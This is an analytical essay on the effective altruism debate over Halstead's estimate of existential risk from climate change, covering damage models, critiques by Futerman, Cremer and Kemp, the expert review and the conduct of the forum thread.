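Burgess and colleagues think a more plausible high-end pathway would bring 2.1 to 3.5ºC of warming by 2100. Economists' projections of the resulting damage range from about 2% to 15% of global GDP. Even on the most pessimistic assumptions about growth, income per person would more than double in most countries. Kemp and colleagues reply that relying on projections of the likely damage is poor risk management. They compare climate policy to fire insurance, which people buy even though the most likely amount of fire damage to their house in any year is zero.

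Critics distrust climate-economy models at the extremes because modellers mostly leave out war, mass migration and financial collapse, for which they have very little data. A model without war can't be used to estimate how likely war is. The headline result is also usually a central estimate, so two models could both project a loss of 5% of GDP but give completely different probabilities of losing 50%.

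Halstead used to criticise these models himself. He changed his mind partly because forecasts of warming fell. When warming of more than 4.4ºC seemed quite likely, the total damage depended heavily on what happened above that level. Few studies covered such temperatures, so modellers' assumptions about them were arbitrary. He now puts the chance of passing 4.4ºC below 1%, given likely trends in policy, and a great many studies cover the impacts up to that point.

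Halstead's main example is a 2019 study by Takakura and colleagues, which adds up nine kinds of damage, from floods and undernourishment to workers' health and lost hydroelectric power. The result supports his estimate that damage would be about 5% of GDP at 4ºC of warming. As for the tipping points that such models omit, he said in his later exchange with Futerman that he couldn't see how the ones that matter at these temperatures, such as the loss of an ice sheet or a weaker monsoon, would come anywhere near an existential catastrophe.

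This is a good answer to the claim that 3 or 4ºC of warming would destroy farming outright. It also gives some reason to doubt the larger indirect effects, because a war over food would require a food shortage, and the models find only modest average losses. But average losses can be modest even if some years are very bad. *Climate Endgame* cites a study of the four top maize-producing regions, in which the chance of losing more than 10% of production in a given year rises from 7% at 2ºC to 86% at 4ºC. If better crops and farming methods have greatly raised yields by then, the world could absorb a 10% loss, but perhaps not during a war or a pandemic. A model of average damage can't show how likely that combination is.

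Kemp and colleagues tried to show how the risks could add up. They list five layers in which things could go badly: emissions, the planet's response, the impacts, the fragility of society, and how people react. If each layer has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe and the layers are independent, the chance of avoiding it in all five is 0.99 to the fifth power, or about 95%, which leaves about a 5% chance of catastrophe.

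The sum assumes that one bad layer is enough to cause a catastrophe. But high emissions would not cause one if the climate were insensitive, and a fragile society might survive mild impacts. If all five layers had to go wrong together, the same figures would give a chance of 1 in 10 billion. The true chance is presumably between these two figures, since a very bad outcome in one layer could offset a good outcome in another. The 1% is also an assumption, and the catastrophe need not be existential. The sum illustrates how much the risk depends on the way the layers combine, but it is not evidence that the risk is 5%.

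### Damage after 2100

A commenter called Karthik raised a different problem with Takakura and similar studies. Longtermists reject pure time preference, the practice of giving a harm less weight merely because it happens later. Yet every estimate Karthik had seen either discounted future damage in this way or stopped at 2100. Karthik argued that stopping at 2100 amounts to giving all later damage no weight.

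Halstead replied that running a model for a million years would be impractical, and that damage before 2100 still matters for the long term. If climate change would cause a collapse this century, a model that stops in 2100 could show it. He added that if this is the most influential century in history, its climate impacts mainly determine the long-term effects. Karthik answered that this wouldn't follow if the century's importance came from AI and engineered pandemics, which climate change might not affect. Halstead said that in that case climate change wouldn't affect the long term much. Karthik disagreed, and compared cutting emissions to the abolition of slavery, which did lasting good by ending a harm that would otherwise have recurred. Karthik also asked why the only choices were 2100 and a million years, when a model could cover 500 years.

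Another commenter thought later damage would be small because people would be rich enough to deal with it. If the world economy grew by 3% a year, it would produce about a quadrillion dollars a year by 2100, enough to pay for removing huge amounts of carbon from the air. Karthik pointed out that climate-economy models already include growth, yet their estimates of the cost of emissions still change enormously with the discount rate, which could happen only if a lot of the damage comes late. A third commenter noted that a major pandemic could end the growth.

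Karthik is right about the cut-off, which matters more because warming is projected to rise from 2.8ºC in 2100 to 3.7ºC in 2150. But a loss of 2% of output every year for 500 years could add up to an enormous cost without threatening civilisation. The objection therefore weakens Halstead's use of these models to measure the long-term cost of climate change more than it weakens his estimate of the existential risk.

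### The chance that the analysis is wrong

A commenter called Noah pointed out that the figure in Halstead's report for the carbon in permafrost, 1 trillion tonnes, covers only the top three metres of soil. The usual estimate for all northern permafrost is about 1.5 trillion tonnes. Halstead also agreed with Noah that the models the IPCC uses leave out many specific tipping points.

Another commenter questioned the passage on the moist greenhouse, a very hot state in which water vapour reaches the upper atmosphere and the oceans slowly escape into space. The commenter said Halstead treated an average temperature of 67ºC as the threshold. In some models, 67ºC is where the climate settles after the change, which could begin after only about 10ºC of warming. Halstead said that someone else had raised problems with the passage and that he needed to revise it. The correction would not affect his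 simplest estimate, which already counts such heat as fatal, but the episode shows that a mistake about an extreme outcome could survive a long review by specialists.

A small chance of a serious mistake can matter more than the estimate itself. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 1% chance that Halstead's analysis is badly wrong, and that the existential risk is 1% if it is. The possibility of error then contributes 1 in 10,000 to the risk, which is ten times his best guess. To keep that contribution below 1 in 100,000, with the same 1% risk if he is wrong, he would have to be more than 99.9% sure that his analysis is sound. Mistakes in the other direction can't cancel this out, because the risk can't fall below zero.

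In 2025, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog published a favourable summary of Halstead's report. Commenters on LessWrong, a forum that shares many readers with the EA Forum, called such high confidence unjustified. A commenter in Halstead's 2022 thread had given a practical reason for caution. After looking into climate change in 2019, they had concluded that it was not a top priority, partly because they expected experts to exaggerate risks in their own field. The early months of Covid then made them trust expert models less and doubt that experts always err on the side of alarm.

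The obvious weakness of the argument from error is that someone has to choose the 1% risk. The same two numbers would give badly priced water an existential risk of 1 in 10,000. Critics need a reason to think climate change would be that dangerous if Halstead were wrong, and the best they have is the possibility of cascades and the shortage of research on them. Halstead's own uncertainty also allows a higher figure, since he struggles to get the indirect risk above 1 in 1,000 but does not rule out 1 in 10,000. The argument is a good reason to raise his best guess, but it does little to change his ranking, which would probably stay the same even if the correction were ten times as large.

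### How the estimates compare

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at 1 in 1,000 over the next century. Halstead thinks this is too high. Futerman puts the amount that climate change adds to total existential risk at anywhere from under 0.01% to 2%.

| Source | What the estimate measures | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
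| Halstead, direct | Human extinction, over all time | Hard to raise above 1 in 100,000 |
| Halstead, indirect | Existential catastrophe | About 1 in 100,000; hard to raise above 1 in 1,000 |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 80,000 Hours, indirect | Human extinction | At most ten times the direct risk |
| Futerman | Addition to total existential risk from all causes | Under 0.01% to 2% |

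Ord's figure is a hundred times Halstead's best guess for indirect risk, but it equals the level Halstead struggles to get his estimate above. The bottom of Futerman's range is compatible with Halstead's estimate, while the top is 2,000 times as high. Someone could hold Futerman's view and still think Halstead is probably about right, as long as they gave some weight to the possibility that he is badly wrong.

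Some critics of EA think Halstead's conclusion is closer to the truth than Ord's. The philosopher David Thorstad, who argues in the blog series *Exaggerating the Risks* that the movement overstates existential dangers, used Halstead's report as evidence that Ord's figure was too high. His agreement is more interesting than an ally's because he has no obvious motive to defend the movement's research. But he and Bentham's Bulldog both draw on the report, so their support does not independently confirm its estimate, and any mistake in Halstead's analysis could carry over into theirs.

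## The dispute over method, evidence and expert review

Some critics objected less to Halstead's figures than to how he reached them. They drew many of their arguments from *Democratising Risk* (2021), a general critique of existential risk research by Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher who later led *Climate Endgame*.

### The techno-utopian approach

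Cremer and Kemp call the school of thought that founded the field, and in their view still dominates it, the "techno-utopian approach". They trace it mainly to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and find it in most of the field's best-known books, including *The Precipice* and *What We Owe the Future*. It combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Transhumanists see value in moving beyond present human biology, for example through much longer lives or greater intelligence. Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of well-being, so they think adding happy people makes the world better. Strong longtermists think that, in at least some choices, people should do whatever is best for the far future. Someone who accepts all three views will conclude that an advanced civilisation could contain a vast number of happy beings, and that failing to build it would be a catastrophe.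 Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that many authors hold only some of these beliefs.

Critics think this approach produces bad definitions of existential risk. Bostrom counts anything that permanently keeps humanity from technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. This puts a nuclear war that kills everyone in the same category as a billion years of fair and sustainable life without much new technology. Ord refers more neutrally to the destruction of humanity's "longterm potential", but nobody can list the threats to that potential before deciding what it is. His definition also doesn't specify how much of the potential must be lost, so two careful researchers could apply it and disagree about which risks are existential.

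Cremer and Kemp also think the field measures risk badly. Most researchers pick a few hazards and ask whether each could kill everyone. The IPCC instead treats risk as a product of hazards, vulnerability, exposure and people's responses. Cremer and Kemp call the question "is this an existential risk?" naive. They would ask how much a given process raises the overall chance of extinction in a particular state of the world, and by which plausible routes.

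Cremer and Kemp's paper came out before Halstead's 2022 report, but it cites a Google Doc he wrote in 2019 as one of several publications without peer review that conclude that climate change is not an existential risk. In a footnote, they complain that he never defined the term. They argue that such conclusions reflect how much researchers know about each hazard. Researchers know little about future AI, so they can tell a complete story in which it kills everyone, and nobody can rule it out. They know far more about the climate, which leaves less room for such stories. Cremer and Kemp warn that researchers who search for a single hazard that could wipe out humanity will drift into science fiction.

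Cremer and Kemp propose separating the science of catastrophe and extinction from the ethics of which futures are worth having. Researchers would state their assumptions, learn from disaster research and recruit people with more varied backgrounds. Assemblies of ordinary citizens would judge the researchers' policy recommendations. Cremer and Kemp want this partly for safety, because governments could use fear of extinction to justify emergency powers or mass surveillance.

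Most of the moral criticism doesn't affect Halstead's estimate. The risk of extinction from crop failure or heat is the same whatever one thinks of transhumanism, and he says his ranking holds even if only people alive today matter. The point about definitions affects his indirect estimate more, because that covers permanent collapse as well as extinction, and Futerman complained that the 2022 report still didn't define collapse. The criticism of hazard-by-hazard analysis is a general version of the objection about cascades. But Cremer and Kemp don't carry out any assessment of the kind they recommend. They say that a more complex assessment will be more accurate, but it would also need many more inputs that nobody has measured. Their paper gives good reasons to distrust a low estimate, but few to think that a better method would produce a high one.

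### Pressure before publication

In a 2021 forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer described how people in EA had reacted to drafts of the paper she wrote with Kemp. The published text was version 28. More than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because she and Kemp expected them to disagree. Many engaged with the arguments and improved them. Others accused the pair of bad intentions or poor scholarship, and some, "often senior scholars within the field", tried to stop publication. These scholars feared that criticism of central figures in EA would cost Cremer, Kemp and their institutions funding from Open Philanthropy and similar bodies. Cremer wrote that she and Kemp didn't know whether this fear was justified, and that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper.

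Several funders responded to the warning the paper's authors had received. MacAskill said he was sorry about their experience, offered to fund in-depth critical work on EA and longtermism, and promised to consider suggestions by the end of January. A grantmaker called Nick said the paper wouldn't count against its authors in his decisions. A commenter from Open Philanthropy said that whoever had warned them did not speak for the organisation. The head of EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of donors, said it also wanted to fund critiques.

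These replies are reassuring about the funders, but they don't contradict Cremer's post, because researchers who expect to lose a grant will stay silent whether or not they are right. But Cremer didn't name the people who had tried to stop the paper, so nobody can check how far they went. She later wrote that people in EA had been kind to her since publication.

The paper's arguments had a more mixed reception. A commenter called Rubi thought it covered too much and often said there was a case for a claim without presenting that case. Rubi's main example was "differential technological development", the policy of speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp write that it is "unclear why" this would work better than bans, and Rubi objected that they hadn't presented the arguments for it. Cremer answered that the paper was closer to a research agenda,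 and that nobody expected the field's founding texts to answer every possible counterargument. Rubi replied that they should at least have answered the obvious ones. That seems fair, since Cremer and Kemp accuse other people of leaving their assumptions undefended.

### How the paper entered Halstead's thread

Eight months later, Skraeling used the paper to criticise *Climate Change & Longtermism*. Halstead had defended his division of climate risk into direct and indirect impacts by saying that it covers everything. Skraeling answered that authors should also explain and justify their framework, especially if others have strongly criticised it. Skraeling identified Halstead's framework with the techno-utopian approach and pointed out that Halstead hadn't cited Cremer and Kemp.

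Halstead said that he didn't know whether he was taking a techno-utopian approach, but that he was not alone in thinking the paper was "not very good". He said it had not been peer reviewed and was not primarily about climate change. Skraeling replied that the paper was about how to study existential risk, which was what Halstead was doing. Halstead then explained that he had picked out everything in the climate literature that mattered for the long term, reviewed the science on each item, formed a view, sent it to reviewers and revised it. A commenter objected that this method was not a theoretical framework, because it assumes that the items are separate.

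Skraeling is right that a paper on method is relevant to a report that applies a method. The objection about lack of peer review is weak on both sides. Cremer and Kemp had raised it against Halstead's 2019 document, although their own paper was a preprint. Halstead then raised it against them while defending a report that no journal had reviewed either.

Halstead gave no argument for his "not very good" verdict, but he had given some reasons earlier. Going by other commenters' replies, he wrote two of the critical comments under Cremer's post. In one, he agreed with parts of the paper but found it too wide-ranging to engage with. In the other, he defended the use of expected value, which is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Cremer and Kemp worry that with enough future lives at stake, even a minuscule chance of saving them outweighs any ordinary good. They suggest that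 the field might ignore risks below some threshold of plausibility. Halstead replied that philosophers such as Bostrom had discovered this problem and done most of the work on it. He added that a threshold would also imply that people shouldn't vote or canvass, since one person's chance of changing the result can be under 1 in 10 million. A threshold is also a difficulty for anyone who wants to use the paper to support climate work, because if Halstead's estimate is right, a strict enough one would exclude existential risk from climate change altogether.

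### Who has to prove what

In their November 2022 exchange, Halstead told Futerman that he still didn't understand why they disagreed. Futerman answered that they had different standards of evidence. In the study of existential risk, he argued, "this won't happen" needs more evidence than "this could plausibly happen". Researchers understand little about how complex societies fail, so a danger they haven't found may still exist. He was therefore willing to learn from imperfect evidence, such as past collapses, theories of how risk spreads and invented scenarios. He thought Halstead required too much evidence before worrying about climate change.

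Halstead thought the disagreement was about what the evidence shows, and doubted that it was about standards at all. He said that in 2016 he had been more worried about climate change than the average researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, but that he changed his mind after reading the research on impacts and seeing the outlook for emissions improve.

Futerman's rule is right in that "this could happen" is a much weaker claim than "this won't happen" and so needs less support. But Halstead doesn't claim that a climate catastrophe is impossible. He puts the chance at about 1 in 100,000. To challenge that estimate, Futerman needs evidence for a higher one, not just a plausible story.

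He has a stronger point about how much a failed search can prove. Suppose someone starts with Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000, looks hard for a route from climate change to permanent ruin, and finds nothing convincing. If the search had a 50% chance of missing a real route, the estimate should fall only to about 1 in 2,000. To lower it to 1 in 100,000 on this evidence alone, the searcher would have to believe that chance was only 1%. Halstead also has direct evidence, such as projections of rising harvests, but much of his confidence comes from not finding a route. Researchers could easily miss an unusual combination of drought, debt and war, though they could hardly miss a runaway greenhouse effect.

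Futerman's account of the disagreement therefore seems better. He told Halstead in the first thread that most of the facts in the report appeared correct, and later that their views would be much closer outside extreme scenarios. They disagree mostly about what to conclude when the known facts don't amount to a catastrophe.

### The evidence on AI and pandemics

Futerman also accused Halstead of applying a looser standard to other dangers. Halstead relies on measured impacts and economic models for climate change but cites surveys and forecasts for AI and engineered pandemics, even though forecasters have no track record over such long periods. Expert forecasters had also assessed climate change and, by Futerman's account, gave a 1% chance that it would be a necessary but not sufficient cause of human extinction by 2100. Futerman was sceptical of such forecasts himself, but wondered why Halstead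 would trust them on one subject and not another.

Halstead replied that someone who reads about the falling cost of making DNA can see in about 30 minutes how biology could cause a global catastrophe in the coming decades. He said he had studied climate change for six years and still struggled to see how it could cause one.

This is a reasonable argument for taking pandemics seriously. A pathogen spreads by itself, so one release could reach most of the world, whereas climate change would have to work through a long series of social failures. But Cremer and Kemp had warned that a simple story can seem more probable than it is. Halstead also handled the AI evidence less carefully than the climate evidence. He had checked the 18% figure in *Climate Endgame* closely, but he wrote in his summary that forecasters on Metaculus expected AI "better than humans at all relevant tasks" in 2042. When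 a commenter asked how he got this from the wording of the question, he agreed that the question didn't state it explicitly, but said he had thought it was implied.

The double standard is less serious than it looks, because nobody in 2022 could have measured the harm from an AI or a pathogen that didn't exist. A researcher who refused to use forecasts would have had to leave those dangers out, and Futerman's own rule is that a danger must not be dismissed for lack of proof. Cremer and Kemp want a higher bar for speculative risks, but most of the cascades that worry climate researchers are speculative too. The estimates for climate, AI and pandemics all rise under a lenient standard and fall under a strict one. Halstead's ranking could hold under either, though the gap between 1 in 100,000 for climate and 4% for AI looks much less exact given how differently he arrived at the two numbers.

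A commenter in the thread under *Climate Change & Longtermism* suspected that if people were unconvinced by the ranking, it was almost entirely because the arguments about AI and pandemics were not well enough grounded. The commenter thought more detail about the climate would not persuade them.

### The expert review

When critics questioned his expertise, Halstead named 19 reviewers. They included climate scientists from Purdue, Bristol, Exeter and the UK Met Office, a conflict specialist and several economists. Others came from EA organisations, and one from the protest group Extinction Rebellion. Most reviewed particular sections, while three commented on various parts. Halstead paid the experts from outside EA to review in depth. He said he had accepted the vast majority of their suggestions and that the process was about as thorough as peer review, but that he alone decided whether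 to publish.

Halstead remembered one main disagreement, with Keith Wiebe of the International Food Policy Research Institute, who disputed some of his claims about extreme warming and agriculture. Halstead didn't describe the objection further. More detail would be useful because his critics think food is the most likely route from climate change to collapse.

Peter Watson, a climate scientist at Bristol, joined the thread after Halstead described him as very positive about the report. Watson said he could give an informed review of "certain physical climate science aspects", and that the report captured those well. He had checked the sections on those aspects much as he would check a journal article. He found the rest interesting and in-depth but couldn't vouch for it as an expert. He had not really reviewed the methodology, and his many discussions with Halstead had felt more like helping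 to improve the work than judging its quality.

Futerman asked whether anyone else had reviewed the methodology. Halstead first said that he had received no comments of that kind, then that the methodology had been reviewed. He explained that he thought Futerman meant negative comments, and that many people had seen the whole report and were free to point out omissions. But a specialist who is paid to check a section on ocean currents may not feel responsible for checking whether the sections fit together, and Halstead did not name anyone who had that job. The review is therefore good evidence that much of the climate science is sound, but much weaker evidence for the final risk estimate, which depends on how he combined the parts.

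Halstead doubted that formal peer review would have done better. He pointed to peer-reviewed papers that he considered wrong, including *Climate Endgame*, and thought readers might reasonably give more weight to a careful researcher who addressed the exact question. The mistakes he found show that journals let errors through, but a journal editor can refuse to publish until an author has answered an objection, and nobody had that power over Halstead's report. Nobody outside had it over *Democratising Risk* either, since its authors also chose their own reviewers and decided when the paper was ready.

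Futerman asked Halstead to publish the reviews, as the IPCC does with comments on its drafts. Halstead said he would ask the experts. He had already asked a couple, who hadn't replied, and he was reluctant to bother people who had given the report so much time. When Futerman later followed up, he got no answer in the thread. Another commenter noted that Open Philanthropy sometimes publishes expert reviews alongside its long reports, and thought the practice worthwhile. Publishing the reviews would have settled some of the argument, because readers could have seen what Wiebe objected to and whether any reviewer raised cascading risk.

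Checking the calculations has also become harder. Halstead made his model of indirect risk public in 2022 after Futerman pointed out that it was locked. Much later, a commenter reported that the links to the existential risk and fossil fuel models led to deleted spreadsheets. The commenter had written to Halstead, who was out of the office, and the thread contains no replacement links. Readers can still follow the reasoning in the text, but without the spreadsheets they can't easily change an assumption, such as the 1 in 500,000 chance of burning all recoverable fossil fuels, and see how the result changes.

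### Deference and the conduct of the thread

Futerman pressed these points because he expected the report to become orthodoxy. He thought few people in EA received more deference than Halstead, so any omission would spread through the movement. Skraeling feared that new members would learn that climate change was "no big deal" without hearing of the contrary research. Halstead said he was flattered but not really a prominent figure.

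Forum readers quickly voted down several of the critics. One commenter had seen every question or criticism below zero at some point during a single day. Skraeling blamed groupthink and a voting system that gives more weight to established users. Another commenter replied that four of the forum's ten most popular posts were outright criticisms of EA and another four were partly critical. A third pointed out that this is compatible with Skraeling's complaint that EA welcomes criticism only in a suitably friendly tone. Skraeling's own tone was often hostile, and the moderators issued a warning. Readers voted Futerman down even though he had apologised in advance for sounding aggressive.

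Halstead worsened the dispute by accusing Skraeling of being Cremer writing under a false name. He assumed this because Skraeling kept citing Cremer's work. Cremer replied in the thread that she had not known about the post and would comment only under her own name. The moderators asked Halstead to stop posting in the discussions with Skraeling, and he apologised for the accusation.

As a result, there was little discussion of the report's contents. One commenter counted about 60 comments and judged that half of one came close to technical criticism, though they later credited Noah's comments on permafrost as well. Another blamed the length of the report, which few people could have read so soon. The first commenter suggested paying someone to spend one to three months looking for mistakes in the report, or asking junior researchers to check it line by line over a summer. Halstead said he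 would welcome such a review.
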